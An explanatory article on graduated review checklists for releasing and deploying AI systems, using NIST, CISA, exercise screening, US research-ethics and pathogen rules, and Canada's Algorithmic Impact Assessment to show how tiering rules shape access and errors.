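# Tiered review checklists for releasing and deploying AI systems, and their effects on use

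## What a graduated checklist is and how it changes who uses a system

A graduated checklist is a set of review questions or conditions that grows longer or stricter as the assessed risk rises. Companies and governments use such checklists to decide whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system, to whom, and on what terms. Someone who wants a chatbot to tidy up meeting notes will usually answer no questions, but a person who wants the same underlying model to hunt for weaknesses in software may have to prove who they are, describe the work and accept monitoring. Computer-security offices and sports doctors also sort cases by risk, and some of the clearest examples come from them.

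Tiered checklists are attractive because they match scrutiny to risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, gathered public comments on AI accountability and supported tiers in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024). One commenter suggested a "baseline plus" approach, in which every system meets a minimum standard and riskier ones take on further duties. A regulator can tie those duties to use, so that a system affecting people's safety or rights gets more scrutiny than one that recommends films. It can also tie them to capability, so that a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time) gets more scrutiny regardless of its intended use. NTIA's example of tiers by capability was a presidential order of the time, which required developers of certain models more capable than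 any yet released to make disclosures to the federal government.

The drawback is that the questions take time to answer, so some people will give up or never start. This makes everyone safer if those people are mostly reckless, but it hinders useful work if they are mostly researchers and small firms with honest purposes.

### The parts of a checklist

A review starts with a trigger, such as a new release, a new applicant, a new purpose, or a test result showing that a model has gained a dangerous ability. Good questions don't help if nothing triggers a review. For example, a firm that reviews only new models will never look at an old model that a customer has just connected to a water plant.

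Reviewers then consider factors that affect the case's risk, such as who the user is, what they want to do, how capable the system is and whether anyone could undo the harm. A combining rule turns the answers into a tier, and each tier has its own requirements. The lowest tier may require only accepting terms of use. Higher tiers require identity checks, logging of requests and outside testing before launch, and at the highest tier reviewers may refuse outright.

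The developer usually decides who gets access to its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would instead put regulators in charge of the tiers, and would sort users by purpose into learning, exploration and frontier work. Whoever decides needs to know the subject. In *Exercise Professionals with Advanced Clinical Training Should be Afforded Greater Responsibility*, Maiorana, Williams and colleagues (2018) describe a case where the reviewer may not. Under screening rules, people who want to take up exercise are sent to a doctor for clearance, but many medical schools teach little about exercise screening, and the doctor may have 15 minutes or less. The applicant pays for an appointment, and the review yields very little information.

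Finally, a checklist needs some way to change a decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets security tiers for federal computer systems. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lets an agency drop a requirement from its tier only if the agency records its reasons and the responsible officials approve them. This stops agencies from quietly weakening a tier, but it doesn't help an outsider whom a reviewer has wrongly turned away. That person needs a stated reason, a chance to supply the missing evidence and, ideally, a second reviewer.

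### Three rules for combining the answers

The simplest rule is to add up points. An older American questionnaire for people about to start exercising, which Maiorana and colleagues describe, worked largely this way. An adult without symptoms was low risk with at most one cardiovascular risk factor and moderate risk with two or more. Known disease or symptoms put a person in the high-risk group whatever the count. Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions in government also uses points. They are easy to explain and total, but good answers can offset a bad one, and the weights hide judgements about which harms matter most.

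Another approach is to let the worst factor set the tier. NIST has agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact on three counts: the damage if its information leaked, if someone corrupted it, and if it became unavailable. The highest rating becomes the tier for the whole system, a rule called the "high water mark". A public flood-warning service may hold no secrets and still be in the top tier, because an outage could be very harmful. NIST's reason is that a failure on one count usually spreads to the others. The rule is hard to game, but it gets stricter with every factor that designers add. If a checklist had ten unrelated factors and each flagged 10% of cases, about 65% of cases would have at least one flag.

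The remaining option is a decision tree, in which the answer to one question determines what the next answer means. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes one for deciding how fast to repair a software flaw. In its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guide*, CISA (2022) has analysts settle four points:

- whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw
- whether they could automate the attack
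- whether it gives them partial or total control
- how badly an attack would hurt essential missions and public well-being

There are four outcomes, from "Track" (repair on the normal schedule) up to "Act" (bring in the leadership and repair as soon as possible). A flaw that scores worst on the last three points gets "Act" if attackers are already using it, and "Attend", one step lower, if there is no sign of that. No path through the tree reaches "Act" without active exploitation. Because exploitation status can change overnight, CISA tells analysts to time-stamp their answer and reassess when news arrives. It also gives them no "unknown" option, so they must choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. This is workable for software flaws, which have a long record, but much less reliable for a new kind of AI model, which has almost none.

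The same request can land in different tiers depending on the rule used to assign them. Suppose a known company wants an AI system to delete outdated customer records. Reviewers score four factors from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe): 0 for the user's identity, 1 for the purpose, 1 for the system's capability and 3 for reversibility, because nobody can recover a deleted record. The total is 5, so a rule that sends totals below 6 to the lightest tier puts the request there. A rule that uses only the highest score puts it in the strictest tier. A decision tree that checks reversibility first and human oversight second might put it in a middle tier if an employee confirms each deletion.

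Exercise screening has used all three kinds of rule, and referral figures exist for each. The counting questionnaire would have sent 95% of US adults over 40 to a doctor, according to a study that Maiorana and colleagues cite. A Canadian form, on which a single "yes" was enough, would have sent 68%. In 2015 the American College of Sports Medicine dropped risk factors and moved to a decision tree. Joy and Pescatello (2016) explain in *Pre-exercise screening* that, under the tree, a sedentary person with known heart disease needs medical clearance, while someone with the same diagnosis who has no symptoms and already exercises regularly can continue at moderate intensity without it. The tree would still refer 54%. Because the forms also ask different questions, the change of rule may not account for the whole fall from 95% to 54%. Joy and Pescatello also report a lack of evidence that any of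 this screening prevents heart attacks.

A later version of the Canadian form comes closest to the graduated idea, since everybody answers a few questions and only those who answer "yes" to at least one get follow-up questions. In *Public Perceptions on the Use of the Physical Activity Readiness Questionnaire*, 442 respondents (43.4%) gave at least one "yes", and the follow-up questions cleared 105 of them. That left 33.1% of the whole group needing a referral. An earlier estimate was that only 1% would need to see a doctor. The larger figure also includes referrals to exercise professionals, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that advance guesses about how many people a tier will catch can be far off.

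### Release, deployment and forms of participation

Reviewers can apply a checklist to a release, which makes a model available, or to a deployment, which puts it to a particular use. For example, after a developer releases a language model, a hospital might deploy it to sort patients' messages. People reviewing the release cannot know most of the ways the model will be used, and those reviewing the hospital's plan can do little about the model's other users.

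Release is also a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The level does not determine who can use a system in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats access separately, as a matter of resources, usability and utility. A model may be free to download but unusable for people who lack the computers or the skill to run it.

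People use a model in different ways. One person types into a chat window. A developer builds a product on the API, a government agency deploys that product on the public, a vetted security tester works with some restrictions lifted, and someone else holds the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. These uses differ most in how much control the model's developer keeps after approving them. With a hosted model, it can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and cut off an account. It can do none of this once the weights are on other people's machines, so a mistaken approval is almost permanent.

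Staged release is a way to learn about a system before that point. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected deployers on a hosted service, where the developer can update or withdraw every copy, and widening access depending on what monitoring finds. The developer would release the weights later, and only if confident that they add minimal systemic risk. Under the approach in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), outside auditors and expert testers get access before the general public. One technical expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a similar sequence, from research papers to an API to the weights. Staged release helps only if someone studies the results at each stage and is willing to stop.

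Developers can also give different users, such as a chat user and a security tester, different access to the same model at the same time. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving defenders an advantage over attackers in computer security, lists three kinds of tools for this: identity checks, controls on what the model will do for a given user, and monitoring of what users do with it.

### Two ways to be wrong

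Reviewers can refuse somebody they should have approved, which is a wrongful refusal, or approve somebody they should have refused, which is missed misuse. These names are safer than the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error", which researchers apply inconsistently. The economists Kleven and Kopczuk (2008), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, use "type I" for turning away a deserving applicant, while the political scientists Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, use it for approving a bad product.

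Both errors can be deadly. Carpenter and Ting cite the painkiller Vioxx, which US regulators approved and its maker withdrew in 2004. A government epidemiologist suggested in a memorandum that it had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Critics of the same regulators blamed the late arrival of a heart drug for more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting caution that this estimate was not based on a rigorous method. The victims of a bad approval can be counted, but nobody keeps a list of people who would have lived had a drug come sooner. A cautious reviewer is therefore likely to hear much more about bad approvals than about harmful delays.

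Kleven and Kopczuk add that some eligible people never apply because the forms are long or the outcome is uncertain. These people are as badly off as if an official had rejected them, but they don't appear in records of refusals. Their loss is therefore even harder to see, which makes the two errors harder to measure.

### A simple model of deterrence

Their model of welfare benefits carries over to AI access in a stripped-down form. Suppose that a use is worth v to the person who wants it, that the review costs them c, and that they expect approval with probability p. They pay c whatever happens and receive v only if the answer is yes. If they care only about the average outcome, they apply when

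p × v > c

The numbers in this example are invented. The work that a use would save is spread evenly between 0 and 20 hours, and the review takes 4 hours. Legitimate users have a 90% chance of approval, so they apply if the use would save them more than 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4 hours. Roughly 78% of them apply and 90% of those are approved, so 70% of all legitimate users gain access. Reckless users have a 40% chance of approval, so they apply only if the use would save them more than 10 hours. Half of them apply, and 20% of all reckless users gain access.

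If reviewers cannot tell the two groups apart and approve 90% of each, 70% of reckless users gain access, the same share as for everyone else.

| | Legitimate users (90% chance of approval) | Reckless users whom reviewers often spot (40% chance) | Reckless users whom reviewers cannot spot (90% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never apply | 22% | 50% | 22% |
| Apply and meet a refusal | 8% | 30% | 8% |
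| Gain access | 70% | 20% | 70% |

So the time a review takes, by itself, removes low-value uses rather than reckless ones. With these values, the share of a group that gains access is p minus c/20, as long as anyone in the group applies. Each hour of review therefore lowers both legitimate and reckless access by five percentage points. The whole 50-point gap between 70% and 20% comes from the reviewers' ability to tell legitimate applicants from reckless ones.

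Hurdles are sometimes meant to remove low-value uses, and economists call these hurdles ordeals. Eyal and Herlitz, who discuss waiting times and form-filling in health care, quote the textbook case, in which one person would gain 100 units from a benefit, another would gain only 10, and a burden of 11 units deters only the second. This makes sense when the benefit is scarce. A hosted AI model with spare capacity is not scarce, so turning away a harmless use worth three hours helps nobody.

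Legitimate users who apply lose the most time. In the example, every 100 legitimate users could save 1,000 hours in total. Those who don't apply forgo about 49 of those hours, and those whom reviewers wrongly refuse forgo about 95. The applicants also spend 311 hours on the review. This burden on applicants is the best argument for graduating a checklist. If reviewers could reliably identify low-risk uses and ask those users for half an hour instead of four, 97% would apply and 87.5% would gain access. However, reckless users would then have a strong incentive to describe their plans as low-risk.

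Longer reviews can still be worthwhile if the added questions give reviewers useful information. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, a more rigorous test takes more effort from all applicants, but it raises the chances of approval for people who meet the standard and lowers them for people who do not. In the example above, if better questions pushed the reckless users' chance of approval below 20%, none of them would apply, even though the review could not catch all of them. Carpenter and Ting reach a less encouraging result for drug approval, where companies also decide what to submit by predicting the regulator's decision. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard. This suggests that reviews for AI access will tend to deter people planning blatant misuse but will still receive borderline applications.

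### Where the model breaks down

The example gives both groups the same spread of values, but reckless users may value access more. If their values ran from 0 to 40 hours, 75% of them would apply despite the 40% chance of success, and 30% would gain access instead of 20%. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets*, Shepard and Wagner (2025) analyse a similar problem in health insurance, where the people who value cover least are often healthy and cost the least to insure. When a public programme ended automatic enrolment, which added one small step, enrolment fell by 33%, and they found that the young, the healthy and the poor were the most likely to drop out. A long AI questionnaire could likewise shut out casual, harmless users if they give up first.

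A review is also a greater burden for some people than for others. In a field experiment in Ethiopia by Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Should you make it easier for people to apply?* (2021), an employer attracted more talented applicants by paying people a small sum to apply. The economists think this happened because applying was a greater burden for the more able jobseekers. *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, by Adda and Ottaviani, offers a theory in which stronger candidates choose to apply because they are more likely to win. Which pattern an AI review follows probably depends on whether good researchers can expect reviewers to recognise good research. Some equally deserving applicants will also look worse on paper. Kleven and Kopczuk mention language barriers and unfamiliarity with procedure, and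 a small foreign laboratory could easily suffer from both.

The model also leaves out alternatives. A person whom one company refuses may turn to a competitor or download an AI model that nobody controls, so v is only the reviewed system's advantage over the next best one. If that advantage is small, even a light review will drive people away, and it will prevent little harm because reckless users will do the same thing with another tool. In the example, 50% of reckless users never apply to the company, but misuse falls by less than 50% if some of them use another tool instead.

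Identity checks have the opposite effect. An honest user who shows a passport loses a few minutes and some privacy, while someone planning a crime hands over evidence. If disclosure deters reckless users as much as another 4 hours of effort would, their access in the example falls from 20% to nothing. Even where reviewers cannot tell the groups apart, it falls from 70% to 50%, while legitimate access stays at 70%. Identity checks are the only burden in the model that deters reckless users in particular, and they require no skill from reviewers. But they work only if the identity is real, since a criminal with stolen papers reveals nothing. They also depend on honest people having little to fear from giving their names, which is not true of a dissident or of a security researcher whose client insists on secrecy.

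## Graduated review of research on people and on dangerous pathogens

The United States has used graduated checklists to review risky research for decades, long enough for researchers to study how the checklists affect useful work. One set of rules protects people who take part in studies, and another controls access to dangerous germs and toxins.

The US rules on research with human subjects followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study. The US Public Health Service began the study in 1932 to record how syphilis develops, using hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men with syphilis until a news agency exposed the study in 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), anyone seeking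 federal health money for research on people then had to set up an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that judges the risks to participants before a study starts. The country has about 2,300 of these boards.

### Three levels of review for research on people

The rules in Title 45, part 46, of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sort studies largely by whether the risk is "minimal", meaning no greater than the harm or discomfort people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests.

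Exempt studies include anonymous surveys of adults and analyses of existing records without names, and most need no board approval. Expedited review is for minimal-risk studies that use procedures on a published list, such as taking a small blood sample. The chair or one experienced member can approve such a study but cannot reject it. All other studies go to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of members must be present and a majority of those present must approve. Expedited and full-board review use the same approval criteria.

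Who the participants are can also change the tier. Several exemptions in eCFR's *Title 45*, the government's current copy of the rules, do not apply to children. A researcher can give adults an anonymous questionnaire about drinking without asking a board, but needs review to give the same questionnaire to 14-year-olds.

### Four categories for research on children

Research on children must also fit one of four categories, set out in sections 46.404 to 46.407, based on how risky the research is and whether it could directly benefit the child taking part. A hypothetical study of severe asthma shows how the conditions build up.

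The researchers begin with old hospital records that contain no names, and this work is exempt. They then want a single blood sample from each of 50 children. Most boards would call this minimal risk, so it falls under section 46.404. The researchers need permission from a parent and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. The other three categories also require both.

Next the researchers want to try a new drug on children whom existing drugs have not helped. Because the drug may have serious side effects but may also help the children who take it, the trial falls under section 46.405. This section sets no fixed limit on the risk, but the board must now find that the possible benefit justifies the risk and that the balance between them is at least as good for the child as the available alternatives.

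The researchers also want an extra chest scan, with a small dose of radiation, only to learn how asthma develops. Because the scan will not help the children who receive it, the board applies section 46.406, which allows only a "minor increase" over minimal risk. The scan must also resemble what these children already go through as patients, and it must be likely to produce vitally important knowledge about their condition. Both parents must normally give permission.

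Finally, the researchers propose giving the drug to healthy children to see how their bodies process it. These children get no benefit and have no condition to study, so the board cannot approve the work itself. If the board thinks the study could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, it can refer the study to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) under section 46.407. According to OHRP's *Research Involving Children*, the office then assembles a panel of experts, invites public comment and makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who decides whether the study can go ahead.

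These categories work as a decision tree in which the answer about benefit determines how much risk is acceptable. A local board can approve a drug with serious side effects for a sick child, but not a much safer experiment on a healthy child if the risk is more than minimal.

This protects children from being used for other people's benefit, but it can leave doctors without evidence. About 70% of medicines lack sufficient data for use in children, according to Shah, Whittle and colleagues in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) defends strong protections but accepts that they may prevent important studies that a board would approve for adults.

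### Boards that disagree about the same study

The categories work as intended only if reviewers agree on what belongs in them. In 2002 Shah and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 boards, 84% of those eligible, and asked them to rate procedures done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. Some of their answers are below. The rows don't add up to 100% because some chairs did not know.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
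|---|---|---|---|
| One blood sample | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Magnetic resonance scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electrical test of the muscles | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

Blood sampling was the only procedure that most chairs called minimal risk. It is odd that most did not rate the drug study the same way, because a child runs roughly the same risk of death on a car trip across town at rush hour, which is part of ordinary life. Chairs who said they relied heavily on the official definition of minimal risk were more likely to rate several procedures as risky, so pointing reviewers to the definition might not make them more lenient.

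They also disagreed about what counts as a direct benefit. Sixty per cent would count psychological counselling unrelated to the research, and 10% would count payment, which the official guidebook for boards rules out. A direct benefit removes the limit on risk, so researchers with a sympathetic board could get a risky study into a more permissive category by adding free counselling.

The chairs were answering alone, from short descriptions, and a board that discussed a full protocol might be more consistent. But boards also differ when they review real studies. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality-improvement project through 14 boards. Twelve approved it by expedited review, while two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. Boards were more divided over an earlier American study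 of cystic fibrosis, which 24 gave full review and seven treated as minimal risk. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, which reports that case, also covers two other protocols that researchers submitted to a total of 35 boards after the coordinating centres' own boards had approved them. The median wait for a final decision was 38.5 days, with a range from 0 to 139.

Some variation is reasonable because hospitals differ in their patients and staff, but disagreement about the risk of a skin test is harder to justify.

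Since 2020, federal rules have required most health-department research at more than one institution to use a single review board. This removes much of the duplicated work, but one board's mistake now affects every site, so the choice of board matters more. GAO found that independent boards, which have no tie to the institutions doing the research, reviewed 48% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Some policymakers worry that boards that earn money from each review will put volume ahead of care.

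### Delays and changes to studies

In the largest of these studies of delay, *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses, looking for features of the trials and of the boards' operations that influence how long approval takes. The sample included only approved trials, so it left out any that researchers abandoned before approval.

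A board's records also miss the time that researchers spend preparing an application. In the project that Patel and colleagues followed, approval took 14 days on average, but the local researchers took 45 days to submit. The authors suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules were partly to blame. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes a similar pattern in a network of genetics projects. Approval took an average of 39 business days, while researchers took an average of 100 days from starting to write the protocol to submitting it. One additional protocol still had no approval after seven months and two resubmissions. Researchers would have had to plan their studies anyway, so review accounts for only part of the preparation time. In the deterrence model, though, that part can discourage people from applying at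 all.

Delays can add up when a study needs many approvals. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites one national study that lost an estimated six to eight months. It also reports extra project costs and a concern that long delays made communities lose faith in research, even though review is meant to protect public trust.

Boards also change the studies they approve. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases and often asked for changes to the research design. Yet in 21% of reviews of studies that posed more than minimal risk, they did not address ways to reduce it, and in half of all reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. Reviewers may have settled some of these points in writing before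 the meeting. Even so, the panels addressed consent forms much more consistently than risks to participants.

### Whether the boards protect people

Neither these studies nor the federal agencies responsible for the boards have measured how much harm the boards prevented. GAO attributes this to a lack of validated measures, and adds that boards are only one of several protections, so their effect is hard to isolate. The health department later gathered experts to discuss possible measures, and GAO closed its recommendation on that basis, but the department adopted no new measures.

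Inspections check whether boards follow the rules, and few boards are inspected, so they don't fill the gap. The Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year, while the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, investigators took a study of a made-up medical device to three independent boards, and one approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test shows that a board could miss a serious problem.

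The Tuskegee study is still the best argument for review boards. The researchers controlled what the men knew, so the men could not protect themselves, and an outside committee with the power to stop the study would have had obvious grounds to do so. People who volunteer for research today also have little means of checking its safety, and many would probably refuse if nobody independent had reviewed it. These are good reasons to require a review, but much weaker reasons to send an improvement project to a full board or to have 14 boards read the same protocol.

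### Rules for dangerous pathogens

Boards that review human research consider what might happen to participants, while the rules for dangerous pathogens mainly govern who can obtain them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) gives the history of these rules. Morse is not a neutral observer, since he co-chaired the committee that drew up the original framework. In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a supplier of microbes. No law prohibited him from having them, and prosecutors eventually convicted him of wire fraud.

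Congress then ordered a list of "select agents", the germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. From 1997, anyone who shipped or received one had to register, but laboratories that only kept their old stocks did not. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium and got one that was probably incomplete.

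Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and use. Laboratories must register, and each person who needs access must give fingerprints and undergo a government background check. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison. By the end of 2012 the programme had more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people.

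At first, the same controls applied to every listed agent, although some were far more dangerous than others. Scientists complained that this made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. In 2010 a presidential order created a higher tier, and a federal panel chose 13 agents for it, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories that hold these "Tier 1" agents need three physical barriers, an intrusion detection system and yearly briefings on insider threats. Staff go through additional checks before getting access and continuing assessment afterwards.

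Certain experiments, including some that could make a disease harder to treat, need further government approval whichever tier the agent is in. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes a review that found four reported violations of this requirement, two of which led to penalties between $40,000 and $1 million. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who wants tighter controls, called the requirement "the one small bright spot" in US oversight of pathogen research.

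### Research output after the rules tightened

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure how the 2001 and 2002 laws affected research, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, excluding review articles and other papers that the rules would not affect, and compared the totals with research funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list, as a control. Morse reports the figures in the first two columns below, and the third is calculated from them.

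| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research became more expensive even where the rules did not apply, so *Klebsiella* research serves as a control. If anthrax research's output per dollar had fallen only as fast as that of *Klebsiella* research, it would have produced about 11 papers per $1 million after 2002 instead of three. Ebola research would have produced about nine instead of six. The general rise in costs therefore leaves a large loss unexplained for anthrax and a moderate one for Ebola.

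It is unclear how much of this loss the rules caused. Morse notes that the analysis did not account for the kind of research or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters. Papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, so a surge in funding temporarily lowers the ratio of papers to funding even if researchers are no less efficient. A comparison with one unregulated bacterium cannot correct for the surge in biodefence funding.

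The number of papers a year also rose, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists fell in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. At least two prominent scientists said publicly that they would leave the field because of the legal requirements. The extra funding may have hidden other losses, since nobody knows how much work the same money would have produced under the old rules.

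Interviews and surveys make it more plausible that the rules explain some of the loss. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Some scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the publication study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Grant interviewed a virologist at a US Army laboratory for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The virologist's clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but by 2010 new staff were waiting six to nine months for access to any containment laboratory. The Army had its own additional rules, however, so the civilian regulations cannot account for all of the delay.

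Dias and colleagues measured research output and did not estimate how many attacks or accidents the laws prevented. Incident reports are the closest thing to a safety record. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. This is reassuring, but no comparable count exists from before the rules, and thefts may have been very rare anyway. Laboratories also reported 639 releases of agents over the same period.

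Many select agents also occur in nature, so a person with some training could collect them without going near a registered laboratory. The rules do more good for an agent like smallpox, which no longer circulates. Insiders are a different problem because they have legitimate access. The Justice Department concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters probably came from a federal laboratory. The continuing assessment of staff in Tier 1 is an attempt to reduce the risk from insiders.

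Most scientists subject to the rules seem to accept the need for them. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the agents should be regulated, and they rated the background check as the most effective part. Scientists who found the rules intolerable may already have left the field, which would inflate the figure. Many respondents also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

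### The 2026 policy on risky pathogen research

In July 2026, the government adopted a new policy on federal funding for the riskiest research, which applies alongside the statutory select agent rules. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) explains that the policy bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could seriously harm society and that produces, aims at or has a substantial risk of producing certain outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. Projects that might meet this definition can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and reviews by the institution, the government and an independent body.

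The policy replaces one from 2024 that relied mainly on a list of pathogens. A list is easy to apply, but it covers harmless work on listed germs and misses dangerous work on unlisted ones. The new definition can cover any biological agent, and institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must check all their proposed and current life-sciences research against it, including research in laboratories with no dangerous germs.

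Reviewers must also predict what an experiment will produce, which is probably at least as hard as rating the risk of a skin test. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear. A cautious institution may well treat borderline work as prohibited, because it can lose funding for mistakes and be ineligible for up to five years. Federal agencies have up to 120 days, which run into November 2026, to publish guidance, so nobody can measure the policy's effect on research yet.

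Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the case-by-case review of borderline projects because no list can anticipate everything biologists might try. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research. By his account, the policy generally excludes research done purely on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy does apply if computer work leads to a biological agent that meets the definition. The White House science office will set up a group of federal agencies to monitor advances that combine biology with AI.

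## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions in government

Review boards often disagree about the same study, partly because they rate its risks by judgement. Canada's federal government uses a points score instead. Before a department lets software make or help make decisions about people, such as who gets a work permit, it must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Each answer carries a fixed number of points. The total puts the system in one of four tiers, called impact levels, and higher levels bring more duties.

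The questionnaire is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which new systems have had to follow since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments to the directive in 2021, 2023 and June 2025, and the last two came with changes to the questionnaire. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the officials who run the questionnaire call it a work in progress.

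### Which systems need an assessment

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that replaces or assists an official's judgement in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes software that does not use AI and software that leaves the final decision to an official. A tool that summarises an applicant's file for an officer needs an assessment, as does one that picks job candidates for interview. No assessment is needed for a spam filter, a chatbot that directs people to government websites, or a program that applies an age limit written into a regulation.

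Research and testing are exempt as long as the results don't affect real clients. The guide explains that the directive should not burden researchers or discourage them from exploring new technology. Even a small pilot needs an assessment as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real people. This is a sensible rule because it spares useful work only until that work puts the public at risk.

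Other exemptions have less to do with risk. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt from the directive because of the law that created it. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments using them to follow as much of the directive as they can. Systems from before April 2020 need an assessment only if a department significantly modifies them.

Before answering any scored question, a department decides whether its software only applies clear rules. This is its most important choice, because if the answer is yes, it has no questionnaire to fill in. Many cases are obvious, but a program that sorts applications by "complexity" could be classified either way, depending on who wrote the criteria and how much judgement those criteria replace.

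### How the score works

The questionnaire has 65 risk questions in six areas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives their weights as of May 2026.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
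| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, sources | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is in Level I, "little to no impact". Level II runs up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV covers everything above that.

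With these weights, good answers can offset very bad ones. A hypothetical system with the worst possible answers on impact and on the kind of decision, and no other points, would score 60, or 36%, and be in Level II. One with the worst possible answers about data, and no other points, would score 55, or 33%, and also be in Level II. Neither case would occur in practice, because real systems score points in every area, but the weights still allow a department to get a moderate rating for a system that could do severe and irreversible harm if it gives good answers about data. NIST's "high water mark" rule, under which the worst factor sets the tier, would put the first system in the top tier.

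### The deduction for safeguards

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to manage the risks. Consultations account for 10 points, and data quality, fair procedures and privacy account for the other 67. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

For example, a system with a raw risk score of 90 is in Level III, because 90 is 53% of 169. To get the 15% reduction, the department needs 62 points for its safeguards, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. The reduction lowers the score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II, whereas with 61 points it would stay in Level III.

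The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and it changes the level only for some scores. If the cut-offs are exactly 25, 50 and 75%, these are the scores it affects:

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 43 to 49 | II | I |
| 85 to 99 | III | II |
| 127 to 149 | IV | III |

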